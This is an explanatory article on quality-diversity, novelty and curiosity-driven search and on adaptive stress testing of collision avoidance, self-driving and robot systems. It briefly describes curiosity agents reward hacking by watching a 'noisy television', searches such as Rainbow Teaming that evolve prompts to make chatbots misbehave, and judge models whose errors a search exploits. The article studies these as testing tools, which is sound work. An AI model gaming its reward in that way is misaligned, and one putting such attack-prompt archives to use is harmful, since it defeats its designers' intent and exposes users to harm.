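# Open-ended and quality-diversity search as tools for AI safety testing and as sources of risk

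## What open-ended, quality-diversity and curiosity-driven search are

A search algorithm looks for good solutions to a problem by trying candidates, scoring them and using the scores to decide what to try next. Engineers have used such algorithms to design antennas that flew in space, chemists use them to look for drugs, and AI researchers use them to train programs that play games. Most of these algorithms return only the best answer they found. Since the 1990s, and mostly since about 2008, researchers have also built algorithms that return many different answers. Quality-diversity search fills a collection with solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Curiosity-driven search gives a learning program extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Open-ended search aims to keep producing new things for as long as it runs. Many of the ideas come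 from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows mutation and selection from biology.

Safety researchers can use these methods to look for many different failures, whereas a search that stops at one leaves the rest for users to discover. But the algorithms maximise whatever score they are given, so with a different score the same code can produce faster robots or better programs. Does their use in finding failures justify work on using them to find abilities?

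### Why ordinary search settles on one answer

Suppose an engineer wants a robot that walks fast. An ordinary evolutionary search generates random designs, simulates each one, keeps the fastest, makes slightly altered copies of those (mutations) and repeats. After some rounds, nearly all the surviving designs descend from the same few ancestors, because the search discards slower designs, however unusual they are. Many algorithms include ways to preserve variety, but Mouret and Clune (2015) point out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that even these tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions and then stop improving.

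The survivors may not even be very good, because a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse although a far better one exists elsewhere. Researchers call a problem deceptive when following the score leads to such dead ends. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) illustrate this with the woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart seems the direct way out but doesn't work, so you have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. They call the intermediate steps that lead to a solution stepping stones. The more ambitious the goal, the less likely its stepping stones are to resemble it.

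### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to throw the objective away. Novelty search scores a candidate only on how far its behaviour lies from behaviour already seen. The experimenter decides what counts as behaviour, for instance the spot where a robot ends up, and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

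ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the behaviours closest to x in the current population and in an archive of earlier finds. A high ρ means that x is in a region the search has rarely visited. Candidates whose ρ exceeds a threshold enter the archive, so repeated behaviours soon score low.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot in mazes whose dead ends run close to the goal. Objective-driven search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before. All other settings were identical. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for objective-driven search and 4 for picking parents at random.

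Their follow-up experiments show limits that matter for testing. When they opened the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs (objective-driven search managed 2), because robots could keep earning novelty indefinitely by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions. When they described a robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in far-apart corridors could count as identical, the success rate on the closed maze fell to 11 in 40. The method therefore depends on someone's choice of what counts as different, and on an environment small enough for the uninteresting differences to run out. A tester using it to look for failures makes the same choice, and will miss failures that differ only in ways the chosen measure doesn't capture.

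### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

Novelty search ignores how well a behaviour performs, which is a drawback for anyone who wants robots that walk well in many different ways. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes a class of algorithms that reward performance but look for many good solutions instead of a single best one. These algorithms divide the space of behaviours into niches and search for the best possible performer in each, treating all niches as equally important, even those where the best performer is mediocre.

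MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune set out in their 2015 paper, became the standard algorithm of this kind. It works as follows.

1. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed.
2. The user chooses a few features of interest, such as height and weight, and cuts each into intervals. This gives a grid, the archive, in which each cell holds at most one solution.
3. The algorithm generates some random solutions, measures the performance and features of each, and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, the better one stays.
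4. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the solution there and mutates the copy.
5. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the copy outperforms the occupant, it replaces the occupant. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until time or money runs out.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose robots are short or tall and light or heavy, and performance is their speed in metres per second. Randomly generated robots have filled three of the four cells at the start.

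| | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | empty |
| After mutation 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| After mutation 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| After mutation 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

For the first mutation, the algorithm picks the tall, light robot and thickens the legs of a copy. The copy is tall and heavy and walks at 0.4. It is the slowest robot in the archive, but it stays because its cell was empty. Next, the algorithm happens to pick this new robot and shortens a copy of it. The result is short and heavy and walks at 0.8, so it replaces the robot in that cell, which walked at 0.5. The third mutation turns a copy of the short, light robot into another short, light robot that walks at 1.0. This one is faster than every robot in the other three cells, but the algorithm discards it because it compares each new robot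 only with the one already in the same cell, which here walks at 1.2.

An ordinary search for speed would have discarded the 0.4 robot and lost the lineage that led to the better short, heavy design. Mouret and Clune argue that because designs in one cell can produce offspring that land in another, MAP-Elites often finds a better overall design than algorithms that look only for the best one, though they presented their experiments as preliminary.

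A tester can adapt the grid by replacing speed with how badly the target (the system under test) fails, and height and weight with features of the test, such as the weather in a driving simulator. The filled grid is then a map of different failures, each the worst found of its kind. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search did not reach one that does. In a safety test, an empty cell can therefore mean either that there is no failure of that kind or that the tester missed one, and the grid does not show which.

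### The curiosity bonus and the noisy television

Curiosity-driven methods apply a related idea inside the training of a single program. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards. It learns badly when rewards are rare. An agent that scores only on reaching the exit of a maze, and never stumbles on the exit, has nothing to learn from. A curiosity bonus is extra reward for situations the agent has rarely seen or cannot yet predict. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the bonus is the agent's own prediction error:

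rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The agent observes xₜ, takes action aₜ and then observes xₜ₊₁. The function φ converts xₜ₊₁ to a list of numbers, the network f predicts that list in advance, and the bonus rₜ is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual list. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding a bonus, so training pushes the agent towards unfamiliar ones.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone, with no game score, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one choice of φ, the agents scored more points than a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games they did worse than random. The researchers explain the high scores by the way designers lay out games, so that seeing new things and making progress go together. This is a reason not to expect the same result elsewhere. Training two curious agents against each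 other at Pong both produced a skill and exposed a software fault. Their rallies grew so long that the emulator running the game broke down, cycling through background colours and ignoring the controls.

The bonus can also trap an agent in a well-known way. Burda and colleagues built a maze containing a television that jumps to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. Experience can't make the next picture predictable, so the error never falls and the agent can keep earning the bonus by changing channels. Without the television, agents with the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without the bonus never found it. With the television, agents with the bonus learned far more slowly, although some reached the goal after long training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes television-watching as reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer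 did not intend.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace both the noisy-TV problem and its first fix to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The fix is to reward an agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself, since there is nothing to learn from noise. This has been hard to implement. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested both kinds of reward in a small world with some purely random cells. The agent rewarded for raw error failed completely. The agent rewarded for reducing error finished with an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, though the two ranges overlap and the result is specific to this noisy world. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, get better results by training a second network to estimate what the old error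 would have been, but they still describe exploration in the presence of such noise as an open problem.

### POET: a search that writes its own problems

In the methods described so far, a person supplies the maze or game, and there is no point in running the search longer once it has exhausted that problem. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that also creates the problems. POET starts with a simulated two-legged walker on a flat strip of ground. It then repeatedly mutates existing courses into new ones with wider gaps, higher stumps, steeper stairs or rougher ground, and trains each walker on its own course. It also tests walkers from other courses on each course, replacing the current walker if another does better. POET adds a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard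 or too easy, and it gives priority to unusual courses.

Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, five times per course, using the same training method. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers had scored above 230, the threshold for solving a course, on all three. The directly trained walkers had settled into a local optimum, approaching the obstacle and then standing still, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. A control experiment that led walkers towards the same courses through gradually harder ones did not reach them either.

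POET can make only a limited range of courses, though, because a handful of numbers describes each one. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledged the limits of this test world and added that the field had no general measure of open-ended progress.

### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a precise definition of open-endedness in 2024. Their paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argues that no system could be superhuman across the board without this property. In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be aircraft designs, game-playing programs or research papers. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict the artifact at a later time T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and 𝔼 denotes its average over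 chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : 𝔼[ℓ(t, T′)] > 𝔼[ℓ(t, T)]

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact. Some still later artifact will be harder for that observer to predict.

Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : 𝔼[ℓ(t′, T)] < 𝔼[ℓ(t, T)]

Let the observer see more of the history, and the prediction of any given later artifact improves.

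The noisy television is not open-ended because it lacks either novelty or learnability. If it shows plain static, the observer soon learns that the picture is static, and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so there is no novelty. If it keeps switching to unrelated channels, there is always novelty, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be incomprehensible to a mouse, teach an engineering student a great deal, and show nothing new to an alien who already knows the subject.

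Hughes and colleagues apply the test with a human as observer. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, passes, but only within Go. Its successive versions found winning moves that professionals would rarely have played, and people who studied those moves played better against it. POET also passes, because mutation makes new courses hard to foresee, but each mutation is small enough that a course's ancestors help the observer predict it. POET stops passing once the walkers can cross every terrain the encoding allows. The definition has a time-limited version for such cases, in which a system counts as open-ended up to some horizon. AdA, for example, a DeepMind agent trained on billions of variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world, plateaued after about a month.

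A large language model trained on a fixed collection of data fails the test. The model could learn the patterns in its data, so an observer could learn them too, and the output would then stop surprising the observer. People may miss this because the data cover more than anyone can remember. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on new data weakens the argument, and that in principle the argument may not apply to a model that receives outside feedback in its context.

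No experiment can confirm that a system meets the strict definition, since novelty must continue forever and every extra piece of history must help. Its proposers suggest looser, probabilistic versions. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They adopt the definition despite its strictness because they think it suits machine learning and gives them a structured way to identify risks relative to an observer.

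Hughes and colleagues note in an appendix a limitation that is more troublesome for testers: "Novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage." Their example is again Go. Self-play produced programs stronger than any human, but adversarial search then found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can keep surprising experts for years without ever exploring the situations that would expose its own weakness.

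### Language models as mutation operators and judges

Quality-diversity search needs a way to alter a candidate and a way to score the result. Both are easy for robots, because a design is a list of numbers, changing a number slightly gives another design, and a simulator can measure how each design walks. Text and computer code are harder to alter, because changing a few characters at random usually produces gibberish or a program that will not run.

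Large language models can alter the items in the archive. When asked to vary a paragraph or a program, a model tends to return something that still makes sense and differs in a meaningful way. Hughes and colleagues cite examples including FunSearch, which evolves programs that encode new mathematical results, and Eureka, which evolves the reward functions used to train simulated robots.

Language models can also do the scoring. They can rate the quality of a story or the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer, which no simulator can do, and assign each text to a cell of the archive. Because they are trained on a vast amount of human writing, they capture some of what people find interesting, which earlier researchers had struggled to write down as a formula. Hughes and colleagues single out two projects that use language models both to generate and to score text, one for creative writing and one,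 Rainbow Teaming, for prompts that make chatbots misbehave. Sheth and colleagues describe agents built this way as generating, evaluating and refining their output with minimal human intervention.

A judge model makes mistakes, and a search that maximises its score will collect those mistakes along with the real successes, much as a curiosity-driven agent can collect reward by watching a noisy television. In a safety test, a prompt that the judge wrongly counts as a successful attack can score as high as one that makes the target misbehave.

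MAP-Elites, tree search and self-play are established, published algorithms that explore a space somebody fixed in advance. Language models also loosen this limit. Frontier open-ended systems use the strongest models to generate their own tasks, code or improvements, with no fixed end point, and they raise rather different worries from the established methods.

### Dual use and capability spillover

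A technology or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a developer can use an archive of prompts that get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot to train the chatbot to resist them, but an attacker can use the same prompts to get those instructions. Hughes and colleagues warn that the creations of an undirected open-ended system could pose dual-use dangers, and that the danger grows when the system acts on the world directly.

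Capability spillover is an improvement in AI systems' abilities that comes from methods developed or justified for another purpose. It can happen without misuse, for example when one laboratory improves a search algorithm to find failures and another reads the paper and uses the method to build a model that is better at writing code.

MAP-Elites is already used for both safety testing and capability research. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page hosted by the French computer science laboratory LORIA, lists among the algorithm's prominent recent uses Meta's search for adversarial prompts against its Llama 3 models and Google's AlphaEvolve, which used it to discover new mathematics. This dual use is not evidence of spillover from safety work, because Mouret and Clune published the algorithm in 2015 with robots and neural networks as their test cases, and the people testing chatbots borrowed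 it later. Spillover would require someone to improve the search for the sake of safety in a way that also speeds up capability research. How often that happens depends on whether testers can use existing search methods or have to invent better ones, and on how soon capability researchers would have made the same improvements themselves.

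## Adaptive stress testing of aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a computer that tracks nearby traffic and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, issues an instruction to climb, descend or stay level, called a resolution advisory. The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), has an excellent record, but studies predicted many more unnecessary alarms as air traffic grew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore began work on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

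Testers of aircraft collision avoidance systems look for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. These are so rare that a tester can simulate random encounters for a long time without seeing one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method in which a learning program controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, and searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Researchers at NASA, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University used this method to test prototypes of the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

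### Rewarding likely accidents

Almost any vehicle will crash if the tester has full control of the circumstances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. Engineers learn little from a crash that nobody could have avoided, so adaptive stress testing ranks failures by probability.

The system under test runs inside a simulator. At each time step the tester's program causes a disturbance, which can be any random quantity that affects the outcome, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another pilot's decision to turn. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and a miss distance that measures how close the run came to failure. The program needs no other information, so it can treat the simulator as a black box. This mattered for ACAS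 X because the FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden.

The program learns by reinforcement learning from this reward:

- R = R_E, if the run ends in a failure
- R = −d, if the run ends without one
- R = log p(x | s), at every other step

Here R_E is a constant bonus of zero or more, d is the miss distance, and p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in simulation state s. This probability comes from a disturbance model that experts write down or estimate from data. The reward uses the logarithm because a learning program adds up its rewards, and adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, the probability of the whole sequence.

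Suppose a run consists of three disturbances, R_E is zero and distances are in feet.

| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of their logs | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −6.9 | Near mid-air collision | −6.9 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.001 | −8.3 | Near mid-air collision | −8.3 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | Aircraft pass 600 feet apart | −600.3 |

Run C is the most probable, but it produces no accident, and the penalty for missing outweighs its higher probability. Of the two accidents, A scores higher because its probability is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 4,000 for B. Most of B looks more ordinary than A, but B depends on one very unlikely event. The miss distance also guides the search before it has found any accident, since a run that misses by 600 feet scores better than one that misses by 2,000.

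### A tree search that controls only random seeds

In Lee and colleagues' method, the search has no access to the simulator's state and controls the simulator only by choosing a seed at each step. A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates "random" numbers, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, then moves forward one step. Because the seeds determine the outcome, the search can return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led there, and the full list of seeds is enough to reproduce an accident.

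The algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use to choose moves. It repeats four steps to grow a tree in which each branch is a seed.

1. It starts at the beginning of the encounter and works down the tree. At each point it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(log N / n), where Q is the average total reward that has followed that seed, N counts the visits to this point, n counts the times the search has tried this seed, and c is a constant. The second term is large for neglected seeds, so the search keeps coming back to them.
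2. If a point has few seeds for the number of visits it has received, the search tries a new random seed there instead. With the settings used for ACAS X, a point with 100 visits has room for about 25 seeds.
3. When the search reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds the point and plays out the rest of the encounter with random seeds.
4. It updates Q for each seed it chose in the tree, and keeps a record of the best complete run so far.

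Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't learn that a slightly sharper turn would bring the aircraft closer together. It can only try random seeds and return to the promising ones.

### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues ran the search on 100 encounters between two aircraft, both carrying ACAS X. They drew the starting positions from a statistical model that Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar records of US airspace, choosing ones from which a near mid-air collision was likely. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no errors. The search controlled only how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory.

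Adaptive stress testing found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters, and in 25 of 100 when three aircraft converged on one point. These percentages are not failure rates for real flights, because the search steered every encounter towards a collision from starting conditions that already made one more likely. The likelihood given for one of these collisions, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, is a probability density. It is useful for ranking accidents against each other but can't be converted directly into accidents per flight.

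The researchers also gave random simulation and the tree search equal time on the same laptop. Random simulation found no near mid-air collisions at any of the time limits they tried, while the tree search found more as the limit rose. Random simulation can find them with enough runs. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of some 75 million encounters, which Lee and colleagues cite, the estimated chance of a near mid-air collision was about 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS. The tree search cannot estimate how often the system fails, as those simulations do, but it finds failures to study with less computation.

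Many of the accidents involved timing. In one, the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds before the first pilot reacted to an instruction to climb. By the time he began to climb, he was below the other aircraft and heading up into it. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot could not respond in time. In other cases an aircraft turned or descended unusually fast, a pilot briefly manoeuvred against the advisory before obeying it, or an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues judged most of these very unlikely in practice. Making ACAS X step in earlier would prevent some of them, but would also give other pilots more alarms.

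The three-aircraft tests revealed something closer to a design flaw. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, each sending the other a message about which way not to go. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, and ACAS X then directs all of them to hold the same vertical rate, so they converge without gaining separation. The developers already knew about the problem when the researchers reported it, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

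All the findings went to the ACAS X developers, and Lee and colleagues say the results contributed to the case for certification. RTCA, the US body that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018. The published accounts do not describe any specific change to ACAS X resulting from the search, so its contribution to the final design is hard to judge. Its main value may have been reassurance that the remaining accidents were unusual.

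Replacing the equipment has been slow. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators said that newer versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article from the US airline pilots' union ALPA, reports that the recommendations that followed include moving new and existing aircraft to ACAS X.

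### Searching for failures in one system and not the other

A regulator replacing a trusted system also wants to know whether the new one fails in situations the old one would have handled. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues run two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and feed both the same seeds. The reward adds the usual terms for ACAS X and subtracts them for TCAS, so it rises when ACAS X lets the aircraft come close and when TCAS keeps them apart. The log-probability of the disturbances is still added for both copies. The search algorithm needs no changes because it can treat the two simulators as one larger black box.

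The researchers searched 2,700 encounters, at three hours each on one processor, and kept the ten best runs from each. Of those 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and these came from 10 starting situations. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 near mid-air collisions under TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting situations. I would give the counts of starting situations more weight than the counts of collisions, since ten runs from one start can be near-copies of each other.

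In one ACAS X failure, the system's own advisories caused the problem. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter, and they passed safely. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed altitudes before the pilots could react, and a stronger advisory in the same direction then brought them back together. In one TCAS failure, the aircraft crossed altitudes three times because each advisory arrived just as the situation reversed. ACAS X resolved that encounter by issuing its advisory slightly earlier and not changing it.

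The ACAS X team already knew that a pilot who accelerates hard against an advisory can cause a collision, and wanted to see other cases, so the researchers added a heavy penalty for such runs by hand. Nothing in the method itself makes it look for a different failure once it has found one.

### Cars, trucks and ships

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The disturbances were the pedestrians' movements and errors in the car's measurements of them. Besides the tree search, they tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the state of the simulation as input and chooses the disturbances directly, so it can learn that a small change of direction helps cause a collision.

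The network found likelier collisions than the tree search in all three test scenarios. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but their figures show this in only two scenarios. In the third it needed 43% as many. They multiplied the tree-search totals by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Compared with a single average tree-search run, the network needed about one-sixth and one-sixteenth as many steps in those two scenarios and about 40 times as many in the third.

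The designers learned nothing from two of the three scenarios, because the pedestrian was to blame. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues had counted every collision as a failure, and they suggest counting only those for which the car is responsible. That requires a formal definition of blame on the road, which is harder to specify than a distance in feet.

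Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) later applied the method to a commercial flight computer that GE was developing, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested the version of ACAS X for small drones and again found that deep reinforcement learning worked much better than tree search. They value the method because independent testers are supposed to discover unforeseen problems, while random simulation often needs an expert to direct it towards problems the expert already expects. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), NASA centres are exploring related adversarial simulations for autonomous spacecraft.

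Until recently the driving tests used simple, academic driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the commercial planning software of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. A simulated vehicle cuts in front of the truck while an adversary distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. When the researchers moved the cut-in point by five metres in either direction, the same adversary caused a collision every time.

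They compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far. This method caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, and each collision cost about 20 times as much in computing ($0.52 against $0.02). But its collisions were more varied and far more probable under the noise model. Adaptive stress testing, which is meant to find the likeliest failure, had settled on rather unlikely ones that all followed much the same pattern, a problem called mode collapse. It had also learned to push the noise to the right unnecessarily before the leftward error that caused the crash.

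The newest work applies this kind of testing to ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) trains one adversary to steer several ships towards a vessel with automatic collision avoidance. Because the adversary sees only part of the simulation, its network has a memory of earlier observations. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, to keep the other ships' behaviour believable. The trained adversary still worked against another version of the collision avoidance software, so a tester could use it to compare products.

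### What the method cannot show

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish verification, which proves that a system meets a requirement for every possible input, from falsification, which looks for an input that breaks it. Adaptive stress testing is a form of falsification. Any collision it finds in the simulator is real there, and anyone can replay it, but finding none may mean either that the system is safe or that the search was poor. Lee and colleagues could not say which was true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found nothing. An empty cell in a MAP-Elites archive is ambiguous in the same way.

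The settings of the search can greatly affect how often it finds failures. In short trials on the truck software, Warner and colleagues got collisions in 96% of runs with one learning rate and in 3% with another. Someone who had tried only the second rate could have concluded that the truck was nearly safe.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This helps only if the most likely failure has been found, and they warn that the search can get stuck on a local optimum. The tree search is guaranteed to find the most likely failure only as the number of iterations approaches infinity. The truck results suggest that the gap between the failure found and the most likely one can be large. Even a correct bound applies only to each single path, and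 many unlikely paths can add up to a substantial risk.

Formal methods can prove that no violation exists, but only in a mathematical model of the system. Other teams have applied them to ACAS X, but had to limit the analysis to its core components and to simplified models of aircraft and pilots. A simulator can run the actual software, but testing in it cannot prove that no violation exists.

Passing a hard test does not mean that a system will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes experiments on eight autopilots, which did not behave consistently enough to support that inference. For example, a car may avoid a pedestrian who runs into the road but hit one who walks. This is a problem for testers who hope to cover ordinary cases by concentrating on the worst ones.

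The results also depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues list sensor noise among the reasons near mid-air collisions can never be eliminated, but their simulated sensors were noiseless, so the search could not find any accident that starts with a faulty reading. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, so some of the sudden manoeuvres probably looked likelier than they are. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the 2025 accident partly to the design of helicopter routes, an overloaded controller and blocked radio messages, none of which exists in a simulation of two aircraft and their avoidance software.

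The disturbance model is the other assumption. Warner and colleagues modeled the truck's sensor errors with a bell curve that widens with distance, instead of measuring the real errors, and treated it as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification could produce. This saves much work, but it fails if real sensors go wrong in ways the curve doesn't describe, such as failing to detect a vehicle at all. They say they have not explored the gap between simulation and reality.

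### Targeted search and capability

Adaptive stress testing is targeted reinforcement learning, not open-ended search. A person fixes the scenario, the disturbances and the definition of failure, and the program looks for the one best answer within those limits. It doesn't invent new kinds of test, and running it longer gives at most a likelier accident of the specified kind. Researchers have tried to make it more varied. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes a general shift from finding any failure to finding diverse ones. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising situations and explores onward from them, among the search methods in use. Even with Go-Explore, someone still defines the failure in advance.

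None of these papers reports that the method improved general AI capabilities, and there is no documented case of it doing so. The testers adapted tree search, deep reinforcement learning algorithms and diffusion models from general AI research. Their own main invention was steering a simulator through its random seeds, which is useful for testing closed software. Developers mostly don't need this because they can open up their own simulators. The code, including NASA's AdaStress toolbox, has been public for years, so anyone who saw a use for it in building stronger systems could have adopted it.

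## Quality-diversity search for failures of robots and driving systems

Adaptive stress testing ranks accidents by probability because the search would otherwise return crashes that nobody could have avoided. Robots that work with people pose the same difficulty. The worst thing a user can do with a joystick-controlled robot arm is push the stick the wrong way throughout, and a designer learns nothing from that failure. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, argue that designers want to know where failure begins, such as how noisy a user's commands can be before the robot misunderstands them, or how close together two objects can stand before the robot confuses them.

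A MAP-Elites archive with noise and distance as its axes shows the designer how far the failures extend and whether any fall in cells where nobody expected them, which a single worst case can't show. The search also doesn't need an estimate of how probable each scenario is, which is hard to get for human behaviour, so the finished map doesn't show which failures will be common.

### A robot arm that guesses what its user wants

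Fontaine and Nikolaidis, at the University of Southern California, tested a published program for shared control. The user steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of several bottles on a table. The program infers from the joystick movements which bottle the user wants and adds its own movements towards that bottle. Each scenario consisted of the positions of the bottles and five sideways errors, of up to 5 centimetres each, in the path of a simulated user. They scored each scenario by the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, and counted a run that reached ten seconds as a failure.

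The researchers compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws candidates from a bell curve and keeps shifting the curve towards the best ones. Each method could simulate 10,000 scenarios per run. The table gives the share of grid cells that each method filled, averaged over five runs.

| Axes of the grid | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
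| Distance between bottles, user's rationality (2 bottles) | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance between bottles, noise in user's path (2 bottles) | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance between bottles, noise in user's path (3 bottles) | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

CMA-ES concentrated on a few bad regions, as expected of a method that searches for one answer. Random sampling did poorly because the distance between two randomly placed bottles is usually close to the average, so the cells for very near and very distant bottles tend to stay empty.

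Some failures were predictable, such as the arm going to the wrong bottle when the user's commands were very noisy. But the arm also failed when the commands were nearly perfect and one bottle stood directly behind the other. It stopped at the first bottle and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the program's cost function, which falls when the arm comes close to any bottle. As the arm neared the first bottle, the program therefore overestimated the probability that this bottle was the goal. When they removed that part of the function, the arm reached the right bottle. A real user could also have freed the arm by pushing the stick as hard as possible against the robot's resistance.

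Nikolaidis's group reproduced some of the failures on a real robot arm with a real joystick. The group also used the failures to redesign the cost function, according to Nikolaidis (2024), *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, a review of its work. The review documents a repair more clearly than the published accounts of ACAS X do.

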